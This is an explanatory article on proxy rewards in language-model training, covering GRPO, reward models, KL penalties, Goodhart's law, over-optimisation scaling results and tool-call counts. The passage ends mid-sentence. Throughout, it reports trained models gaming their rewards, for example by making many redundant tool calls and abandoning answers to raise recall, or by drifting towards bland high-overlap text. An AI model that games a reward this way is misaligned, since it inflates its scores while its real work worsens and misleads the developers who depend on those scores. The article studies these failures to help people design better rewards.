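# Reward signals that favour volume or familiarity in language model training

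## What is being rewarded, and how training uses it

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far, and writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, some procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes the answers with high rewards more probable.

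The target is what the developer wants from the model, such as a correct and useful answer. A computer can rarely measure the target directly, so training uses a measurable score instead, called the proxy reward. Some proxy rewards are simple counts or comparisons, such as how many searches the model makes, how much people use it, how fast its text spreads, or how closely an answer matches existing text. These numbers are easy to collect and may rise with quality up to a point. Past that point, a model can keep raising its score while its work gets worse.

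### One prompt, five answers

A training question might ask, "In which city did the composer of *The Magic Flute* die?", with "Vienna" stored as the correct answer. Answering it takes two linked facts, who the composer was and where he died. The example is made up, but it follows the procedure that Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) used to train a small model on questions of this type in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*.

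The policy, which is the model in training seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability, writes five answers. They differ because the model draws its tokens at random, the probable ones more often. Suppose two answers come out as Vienna, two as Salzburg and one as Prague. A checking program gives 1 to each match with the stored answer and 0 to everything else, so the mean reward is 0.4. Training then computes an "advantage" for each answer, its distance from the group's mean in units of the group's standard deviation:

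$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}$$

The standard deviation here is about 0.49, which gives each Vienna answer an advantage of +1.22 and each of the other three −0.82. Training then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the tokens of the Vienna answers more probable and those of the others less probable, with a stronger push where the advantage is larger. Once an answer's probability has moved 20 per cent in the favoured direction, moving it further brings no more gain from that batch. This method, repeated for each question, is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

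Behind it stands a more general formula. For a policy $p$ with parameters $\theta$, a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) gives it as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

To raise the expected reward $J$, training moves the parameters in the direction that makes each sampled answer more probable, weighted by that answer's reward. GRPO replaces the reward in the formula with the advantage.

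This calculation uses only each answer's score. A lucky guess of Vienna earns the same reward as an answer based on the right encyclopedia page, because the checking program compares only the final word. If all five answers are wrong, all five advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

### Where the score comes from

The checking program provides a programmatic reward, which is a score computed by a fixed rule without a learned model. Answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests all provide rewards of this kind, which suit mathematics and code best. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes exact checks in those fields as reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy. That description is fair when a number is compared with a known answer, but less so when a program only has to pass a few weak tests.

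Exact matching is harsh on wording. "The Austrian capital, Vienna" scores 0 against "Vienna". Many programs therefore give partial credit with three measures. Precision is the share of what the model produced that is right, recall is the share of what the developer wanted that the model produced, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

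Such scorers usually drop articles and punctuation first, which leaves three words, "austrian capital vienna". One of the three matches, so precision is 1/3. The stored answer's only word is present, so recall is 1, and F1 is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which lies nearer to the smaller number, so perfect recall cannot make up for poor precision. The answer "not Vienna" would score 0.67, because the program counts matching words without processing what they mean together.

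For much of what people ask of a language model, no such rule exists. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted models that wrote good summaries or continued a story in a given style, and for tasks like these they judged programmatic rewards to be "poor proxies for our true goals". They trained a reward model instead, a second model that learns from human choices and outputs a score. A labeller read four texts that the language model had written for the same input and picked the best. The reward model $r$ then learned to predict the pick, with the probability of choosing text $b$ set to

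$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

If one text scores 1 and the other three score 0, the predicted chance that the labeller picks the higher-scoring text is 48 per cent. The team asked labellers to choose a text because people in early trials could not give consistent marks on a fine scale. The method also works with two texts at a time, which is how the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it.

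Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new answers without asking anyone, but it only approximates human judgement. On four-way choices about sentiment and summaries, Ziegler and his co-authors agreed with each other only about 60 per cent of the time, where chance would give 25. They agreed with the labellers they had hired 38 per cent of the time on sentiment and 46 per cent on summaries.

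### The reference model and the KL penalty

Before reinforcement learning starts, the developer keeps a fixed copy of the model. This is the reference model, and it serves to measure how far the policy has drifted. (A reference text is something else: an existing human or expert text with which an output is compared.) Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a charge for drift from the reward. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\rho$ for the reference model, the reward they trained on was

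$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the policy now gives some answer eight times the probability that the reference model gives it. The natural logarithm of 8 is 2.08, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.21 from the answer's reward. It is called a KL penalty because the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities.

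The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and developers choose it by trial. Jayadas and colleagues used 0.001. Ziegler's team found that runs with the same $\beta$ could end at quite different distances from the reference model, so for some experiments they chose a target distance and let the program adjust $\beta$ by at most 2 per cent at a time to stay near it.

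The usual reason for the penalty is that the policy may otherwise exploit errors in the reward model. Ziegler's reward model was trained, at least at first, on texts generated by the reference model. Its scores are unreliable on very different texts, and the penalty keeps the policy from producing them. The penalty also preserves variety in the output. In the story task, labellers judged only the style, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

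The penalty, though, measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model, not how good an answer is. An excellent answer that the reference model would hardly ever have written receives the same penalty as a bad one with the same ratio of probabilities under the two models.

### Four signals

A developer can put almost any number into the place of $r$. Four kinds of number concern volume or familiarity.

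Tool calls are requests that the model sends to a search engine, database, program or other service. To search, the model writes a query in an agreed format. The software around it pauses the model, runs the search, adds the results to the model's context and lets it continue. Jayadas and colleagues returned five passages per query, allowed at most ten turns and based the reward only on the final answer. A developer who wants thorough research might add 0.1 to the reward for every search.

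Usage signals record how people use the model, including the requests they send, their return visits, likes and shares. A company might, for example, reward the kind of answer after which people come back the next day. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert also counts signs of displeasure, such as asking for the output again, closing the tab or writing an angry message.

Speed of spread is a usage signal that counts use within a set period, for example the number of shares in the first hour after someone posts a text. It can rank texts differently from total use. An article that gets 500 shares in its first hour and none afterwards ranks higher on speed than one that gets 20 shares a day for a year, even though the second gets 7,300 shares in total.

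The last kind of reward is for closeness to existing text. In the simplest case, the reward for a summary is its F1 score against a human editor's summary. A developer can also reward generally familiar text without using a reference. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), a second language model assigns a probability to each token of the answer in turn, and a less probable token receives less reward.

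An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program sends requests to another. "Rewarding API calls" may mean rewarding the calls a language model makes or the calls customers make to the model. If a customer sends one question and the model runs forty searches to answer it, the first count is forty and the second is one. The incentives also differ, because calls the model makes usually add to the cost of an answer, while calls customers make usually bring in revenue. A request that the model sends is a tool call, and a count of the requests that people or their programs send to the model is a usage signal.

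### Why developers choose them

The obvious reason to use a proxy is that human judgements are expensive. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human comparisons to train their summarisers, while counting searches takes a line of code. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) attribute the lack of careful measurements of over-optimisation to the expense of human preference data. Over-optimisation means training past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings a better result on the target. For their own experiments, they replaced the human judges with a fixed model.

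The timing of the reward also matters. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the usual reward for a language model as a single number at the end of the output. A research task with thirty searches would then get one number for all thirty. By contrast, a count of tool calls grows during the task, and the cross-model score has a value for every token.

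Developers can also use these signals without an expert. They can read a server log themselves, for example, whereas they would need a lawyer to judge a legal memorandum. A task may also have no correct answers to compare responses with, or its correct answers may not settle whether a response is good. *Soft-SVeRL* looked for a reward for such tasks that needs only the prompt and the response.

The four do not share these advantages equally. Return visits happen days after the answer, which is slow for training. A reference text may need an expert, but only once, to write it. Using a proxy is also not a mistake in itself. Lambert points out that training on human preferences, which are a proxy, made chatbots better to use and improved their mathematics and coding.

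### Reported or trained on

A metric can be used to evaluate a model or to train it. Ziegler and colleagues reported scores for their summaries on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with human summaries. They trained on the reward model, so ROUGE had no part in the updates, and a high score would be a finding about the summaries. Earlier researchers had used ROUGE as the reward. A high score is then partly a product of the training, and researchers have to check by other means whether the summaries got better.

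Using a score to choose between versions of a model also favours whatever the score rewards, though much more weakly than training on it does. Jayadas and colleagues saved their model every ten steps, tested every saved version, and picked the best one. They had no separate set of questions for making this choice, so they reported its results on the same tests they had used to pick it. No update used those test scores, but the choice favoured versions that happened to do well on them. The same effect occurs when a company picks between two finished models by their number of weekly users.

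### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Social scientists described the general problem in the 1970s. The British economist Charles Goodhart did so in a paper for a Sydney conference in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first reference to "Goodhart's Law". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives as the original wording that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" as soon as "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart had in mind central banks that steered by whichever measure of the money supply had tracked incomes best, after which it stopped tracking them. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) turned it into a rule about measures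 and targets. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the form most people now quote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The American psychologist Donald Campbell had independently reached a similar law. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented in 1974, he held that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana, where contractors who were paid by the gains in pupils' test scores taught the answers to the test.

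Campbell's contractors knew what they were doing, but a policy in training doesn't need to, because the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable regardless of why they scored well.

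## Why a higher score can mean worse work

Suppose a developer wants thorough research and sets the reward to accuracy plus 0.05 for every tool call. One policy makes three calls per question and answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, so its mean reward is 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95. Another makes sixteen calls and answers 30 per cent correctly, perhaps because search results crowd the question out of its context. Its mean reward is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.10. Training on this reward moves the model towards the policy that is usually wrong. (The numbers are made up.)

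The individual scores look sensible, because a correct answer earns a full point more than a wrong one with the same number of calls. The sixteen-call policy has the higher total because it receives 0.8 on every question, including the 70 per cent it gets wrong.

A smaller bonus $b$ reverses the order. The two policies tie when

$$0.8 + 3b = 0.3 + 16b, \qquad b = \frac{0.5}{13} \approx 0.038$$

At a bonus of 0.03 per call, the accurate policy scores higher, by 0.89 to 0.78. But this threshold holds only for this pair of policies. If another policy makes forty calls with the same 30 per cent accuracy, the bonus must be below 0.5/37, or about 0.014. Without a limit on calls, any positive bonus can favour the less accurate policy. Even at 0.001 per call, a policy with 30 per cent accuracy scores higher once it makes more than 500 extra calls.

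Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, shrinking a per-call bonus weakens its effect only on questions with some right and some wrong answers. Suppose all five answers to a hard question are wrong, after 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 calls. Their advantages would all be zero without a bonus. Once a bonus is added, the rewards differ only because of the number of calls, and the division cancels the size of the bonus. The eight-call answer gets an advantage of +1.91 whether the bonus is 0.05 or 0.005. The same happens on easy questions where all five answers are right.

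### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a measure can diverge from a goal under optimisation pressure. All four can affect call counts and similarity scores.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Their model is simply a measure equal to the goal plus a random error, so that choosing high scores also chooses large errors. A summary with a very high F1 score against an editor's version is probably good, and it probably also happened to use the editor's words. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality $X$ of an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

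$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + (\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[\hat{X}])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

where $Z$ is the error. When quality and error vary equally, a summary that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. No inexact measure escapes this effect, but it is mild. A higher score still means higher expected quality, so noise of this kind cannot by itself make the work worse.

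Extremal Goodhart can make a higher score mean worse work, because a pattern found in ordinary data may not hold at extremes. Suppose a developer finds that, in old logs where the model made one to five tool calls, each extra call went with better answers. Training then pushes the model to make forty. The straight line in the logs may be the start of a curve that flattens at eight calls, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Or conditions may change, for instance when the results no longer fit into the model's context, which they call a change in regime. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and treats the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

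In causal Goodhart, the measure correlates with the goal, but changing the measure does not change the goal. For example, a careful model may both search more and check its reasoning more, so search calls and accuracy rise together in the logs. Rewarding calls then increases the number of calls but not the amount of checking. In the crudest case, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, an agent sets the measure directly, as when a model sends the same query sixteen times.

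Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. For example, a search provider that charges per request could spread its results over more pages, so that every question takes more requests. Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss the "cobra effect", named after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect the British bounty on dead ones. Gao and colleagues use "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates its own proxy. They judged their GPT-3 models, which had at most 6 billion parameters, too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for more capable models.

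### The over-optimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied how far a developer can optimise against a proxy reward model before the true score starts to fall. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. After setting aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing, they used the rest to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and measured the gold score at each stage.

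They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays as it is, writes $n$ answers to each prompt, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its distance from the reference model follows from $n$ alone: the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, with natural logarithms. The other way was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score set to zero at the start, the fitted curves were

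$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the decline offsets that rise. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and its height is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$ and its height is $\beta d$.

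With made-up coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1 when $d = 2$. The KL divergence there is 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. A developer who picks from 22,000 answers reaches $d = 3$ and a gold score of 0.75, losing a quarter of the gain while sampling 150 times as many answers. At $d = 4$ the gain is zero. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when $\log d = 1.5$, or $d \approx 4.5$, and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance.

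One could also use the formulas to predict the peak before reaching it. Under best-of-n, the gold score divided by $d$ is $\alpha - \beta d$, a straight line. In the made-up case, this ratio is 0.875 at $d = 0.5$ and 0.75 at $d = 1$, which is enough to place the peak at $d = 2$. Real measurements are noisy, so one would need more points. For reinforcement learning, one would plot the ratio against $\log d$ and leave out the earliest part of training, where Gao and colleagues think their formula probably fails.

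The team chose both formulas by trying out shapes for the curves, which is weak support on its own. The best-of-n formula has stronger support because they settled on it with data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they then ran the experiment up to 60,000. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score.

With larger proxy models, the peak was higher and came at a greater distance. In reinforcement learning, the team could keep $\alpha$ fixed for all proxy sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same distance.

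Gao and colleagues suggest that $\alpha$ is lower than the slope of the proxy score because of regressional Goodhart, and they attribute most of $\beta$ to extremal Goodhart. This is a reasonable interpretation, since noise alone would not bend the curve downwards.

Two of their findings limit what the KL divergence can be used for. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. Adding a KL penalty also failed to raise the gold score at any given distance. It only made the run settle earlier, much like early stopping. The team cautioned that other training settings might change this result.

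They also calculated the effect of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the proxy $k$ times along the way. If each stage covers $d/k$ and follows the same curve, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. Going from one stage to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) presents these diminishing gains as a finding, but Gao and colleagues derived them from assumptions and left the experiment to future work.

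The main gap in the design is that it treats the gold model's scores as the truth, including any mistakes the model makes about what people want. The curves therefore leave out one source of over-optimisation.

### A test with newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, which the 2022 experiments had left without a clear formula. In their theoretical model, the gain over the reference model can never exceed

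$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the braces sets the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is at most about 13, so in this model a KL divergence beyond 13 does not raise the limit and only moves the policy towards errors in the proxy.

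The team trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40 per cent. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost equally well (an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), while growth in proportion to $M$ fitted badly, at 0.571. The advantage of the square root was clearer for the two larger proxies. When the team added noise that changed a third of the labels, the pattern held but the fit was looser.

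This supports the general picture on current models, but only for choosing among answers a fixed model has already written. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning. They did not train a policy or ask people to judge the answers. They mention that Rafailov and others found the same rise and fall in 2024 with methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

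### Why the target turns down

The curves show a decline but not its cause. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. An invented example with two quantities illustrates most of it.

Suppose a model has a fixed budget of tokens for each answer. It spends a share $s$ on reasoning and a share $q$ on search queries, where $s + q$ cannot exceed 1. For simplicity, assume that only reasoning improves the answer, so the target is $s$. The proxy is $s + 2q$. Training starts with the budget unused and moves in the direction in which the proxy rises fastest, adding two parts of queries for each part of reasoning. Both shares grow, and the target improves, until the budget runs out at $s = 1/3$ and $q = 2/3$. The model can then raise the proxy only by replacing reasoning with queries, so it ends at $s = 0$ and $q = 1$. Over the whole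 run, the proxy rises from 0 to 1.67 to 2, while the target rises from 0 to 0.33 and then falls back to 0.

With $2s + q$ as the proxy, the model uses up its budget at $s = 2/3$. It then raises its score by replacing queries with reasoning, and the target rises to 1. Optimizing either proxy improves the target at first, so a developer who watched only that stretch could not tell which proxy would fail.

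Karwowski and colleagues proved the general version for problems with finitely many states and actions. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in that space. If the angle between the proxy and target rewards is below 90 degrees, training raises both at first, while it moves through the interior. When training reaches a face, it has to continue along it, and the new direction may lower the target reward. The same can happen at each later face.

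Their stopping rule needs an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the target. Training stops as soon as the next step would bring too little proxy reward for the distance it covers:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert$$

$J$ is the expected proxy reward of policy $\pi_i$, $\eta_i$ is the point that represents this policy, and $\lVert R \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction within the space of possible policies. For the proxy $s + 2q$, the angle to the target is 63 degrees and the threshold is 2.0. The proxy rises by 2.24 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by 0.71 along the budget limit, so the rule stops the model at the limit, where the target is highest. For $2s + q$, the threshold is 1.0. The rule again stops the model at the limit, but here the model misses a third of what it could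 have reached. The rule stops there because it guards against a fall in any target within the angle, and some of those targets would have fallen if the model had continued.

The experiments show the same trade-off. The team trained on a range of small artificial problems, such as grid worlds and random decision trees, using proxies at various angles from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the runs, so a misspecified proxy often didn't cause this decline. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the problem.

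Nobody can apply the rule exactly to a language model, because the model's states include every text it might have written so far. The angle is also unknown, though the team suggests estimating it where a developer can buy some expert judgements. The rule still offers a warning sign. When each further step away from the reference model raises the proxy reward by less, the remaining gains are more likely to come with losses on the target.

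### When a KL penalty fails

Whether a KL penalty can stop the policy from exploiting the proxy's errors depends on how often those errors are enormous.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. They prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high mean reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. If the heavy tail comes from the error, the reward can rise this way without any improvement in quality, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

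When the reward has a heavy tail, a policy can exploit more extreme reward errors with less KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes an answer with a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, so rewards above 1,000 occur once in a million answers. If a new policy produces such answers 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its mean reward rises by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. If it instead produces answers with rewards above 100,000 one time in 10,000, the gain is still at least about 10, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0013. With a light tail, such as a probability of $e^{-t}$, either change would require a KL divergence of about 10.

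A KL penalty does not protect the target when the proxy's errors have heavy tails. A fixed cap on the KL divergence does not help either. Kwa and colleagues expect that with a cap, quality would probably stay near its starting level. Their theorem shows that policies that fail in this way exist, but training may not find them.

When the error has light tails and is independent of quality, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty, provided quality itself has no upper limit. This result depends on independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of quality and its errors have light tails, but only answers of middling quality have any error. The highest scores then nearly always belong to middling answers with large errors in their favour, because excellent answers are scored without error and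 extremely high quality is rarer than an extremely large error. As selection on the proxy gets stronger, expected quality falls back to average.

The team tested two public reward models to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts from a chat model, and the scores mostly looked normally distributed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for high-scoring nonsense and found little. A policy that used the highest-scoring example 1 per cent of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in mean reward for a KL divergence of 13. This is evidence for light tails, though no search can cover all possible texts.

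It also doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors of reward models depend on quality, so the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the public ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines whether optimising too far is merely useless (the weak law) or harmful (the strong law). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a version that does not assume independence.

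A bounded reward, such as F1 or a score of 0 or 1 for correctness, rules out the catastrophic case. Shares and visits are more worrying, since a few texts may collect most of them. A developer can clip such numbers, but clipping is harmless only if the extreme values carry no information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system with clipped rewards, which would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

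### Counts and similarity scores

A model can over-optimise both a count of calls and a similarity score, but in different ways. The count has no built-in limit, and the fortieth call adds as much reward as the first. The incentive to make more calls therefore never weakens, and the developer has to set a cap.

Limiting the number of calls is not enough by itself. If the limit is ten and each call earns a bonus of 0.05, a policy that makes ten calls earns 0.35 more in bonuses than one that makes three, which outweighs a loss of up to 35 percentage points of accuracy. A developer who will accept a loss of at most 5 points has to keep the bonus per call below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Under GRPO, even a bonus that small does not help on questions where all the answers are right or all are wrong. The rewards then differ only in the bonus, and dividing by their standard deviation makes the push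 towards more calls as strong as it was with the larger bonus.

A model gets the maximum F1 score of 1 by reproducing the reference text, but it cannot reliably predict which of many good texts will be the reference. For example, four editors might write these headlines for the same article: "Council approves riverside housing", "Council approves 400 flats", "Council approves disputed plan" and "Council approves Mill development". One is picked at random as the reference. A model that writes any of these headlines scores 1 if that headline is picked and 0.5 otherwise, an average of 0.625. A model that writes only "Council approves" has perfect precision and a recall of one half each time, so it averages 0.67. It earns a higher reward for writing only the words that all the headlines share, though none of the editors would have printed the result. A reward for text to which another language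 model assigns high probability can also favour common wording, even without a reference text.

The ceiling therefore limits the score but does not stop the work from getting worse. It also makes the failure harder to notice. Runaway searching raises the bill and is visible in any graph of calls per answer. The slide towards "Council approves" looks like steady improvement on the F1 graph, so the developer will find it only by reading the headlines.

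## Rewarding the number of tool calls

A model can learn to make more and more tool calls even when it isn't directly rewarded for making them. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to answer chemistry questions using databases and calculators. To find a compound's molecular weight, for example, the model calls one tool to look up the compound's database number and passes that number to another. Each question needed between two and six calls, 3.15 on average, and came with a list of the correct calls.

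In one run the reward was recall, the share of the listed calls that the model made with the right tool and arguments. After 100 training steps the model made an average of 18.33 calls per question. The software allowed at most 16 turns, so some turns must have included more than one call. About half of the calls went to a tool the model had already used on the same question. When any call that named a needed tool was counted as right, recall was 98.25 per cent and precision was 19.70 per cent. On 97 per cent of the questions the model used up its budget without giving an answer.

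Before training, the same model had a recall of 86 per cent and a precision of 85 per cent, and it answered 54 per cent of the questions correctly. After training, it answered at most about 3 per cent correctly, because it left the rest unanswered. The reward gave no credit for repeats or wrong calls, but it did not penalise them either, so any call with some chance of matching the list raised the expected reward.

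The team also trained the model with three rewards based on F1, which takes precision into account. One compared only the names of the tools, and another also compared the arguments. The third combined F1 for tool names with a check that the final answer contained the values the tools had returned. Under all three, the model made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question, seldom repeated a tool, and always stopped within its budget. None of these runs began with supervised training on worked examples, which might have hidden a fault in the reward. The comparison covers only one model and one set of questions, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

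### When an extra call pays

Suppose a question needs $g$ calls and the model makes $n$, of which $h$ are right. Recall is $h/g$, precision is $h/n$, and F1 simplifies to $2h/(n+g)$. For a question that needs three calls, this gives:

| Calls made | Right calls | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
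| 18 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Under a recall reward, a model scores higher for making eighteen calls that include all three needed ones than for making three calls with one mistake. F1 reverses this ranking, with 0.29 for the eighteen calls and 0.67 for the three.

Suppose the model has made three calls, two of them right, and could add a fourth. Under recall, the fourth call raises the expected reward if it has any chance of being the missing one. Under F1, it does so only if that chance is above $h/(n+g)$, which is half the current F1 score, or one in three here. If the model has made only two calls and both were right, the next one needs a chance above 40 per cent. F1 therefore stops the model from trying everything, but in this second case it also discourages a reasonable attempt with a 35 per cent chance of success.

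Other developers have seen the same danger in rewarding recall. *Synthesize and Reward*, a 2026 paper on multi-step tool use, warns that a pure recall reward encourages extra calls. *DynaSearcher* (2025) rewarded a search agent for the share of relevant documents it retrieved, but also penalized retrievals so that the agent would not pursue recall alone. It is still easy to design a reward that does not discourage extra calls. The reward in *MATCH* (2026) neither rewards nor penalizes a call that matches nothing on the list, but it imposes a fixed penalty for leaving out a required block of calls.

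Even perfect tool calls are only a proxy for a correct answer. Dariani and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B supervised training, then reinforcement learning that rewarded the F1 score of its calls. Reinforcement learning raised F1 for tool names from 94.75 to 95.93, but the share of correct answers fell from 69.5 to 64 per cent. The drop of 11 questions out of 200 could be due to chance, and the same procedure improved Qwen's answers by 3 points. But the reward did not depend on the answer, so training did nothing to prevent such a loss.

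### More calls without any bonus

Tool use can increase even when only the final answer is rewarded. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, which solved mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. During reinforcement learning, which followed supervised training on tool use, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 turns with tool calls per problem on the AIME, an American competition for school pupils.

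Some of that increase was probably useful. The model solved 10 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems before any of this training and 40 per cent after it. To estimate how many calls could be justified, the team used a bound called tool@1024. For each problem, they took 1,024 attempts by the model before reinforcement learning and found the largest number of calls in any correct solution. If the correct solutions to a problem used one, two and four calls, that problem contributes four. The bound is the average of these maxima.

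The trained models exceeded this bound at all three sizes. The bound is generous because it takes the maximum, but it describes the earlier model, and a model that has learned to solve harder problems may need more calls. Exceeding tool@1024 therefore suggests waste but does not prove it.

A second experiment is better evidence. The team continued training with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and subtracted 0.05 per call from correct answers only. A correct answer with the maximum of 16 calls still earned 0.2, far more than a wrong one. Across three tests, the 7-billion-parameter model's calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The 32-billion-parameter model made about 60 per cent fewer calls with slightly higher accuracy. Roughly two-thirds of the smaller model's calls had therefore added almost nothing to its accuracy across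 the three tests, although its score on the 2024 AIME dropped from 40 to 36 per cent.

Zeng and colleagues propose two causes. One is the reward itself. Let $P$ be the chance of a correct answer, $R$ the reward for it, $\Delta C$ the extra cost of using the tool, and $\lambda$ the weight that the reward gives to cost. A call is then worth making if

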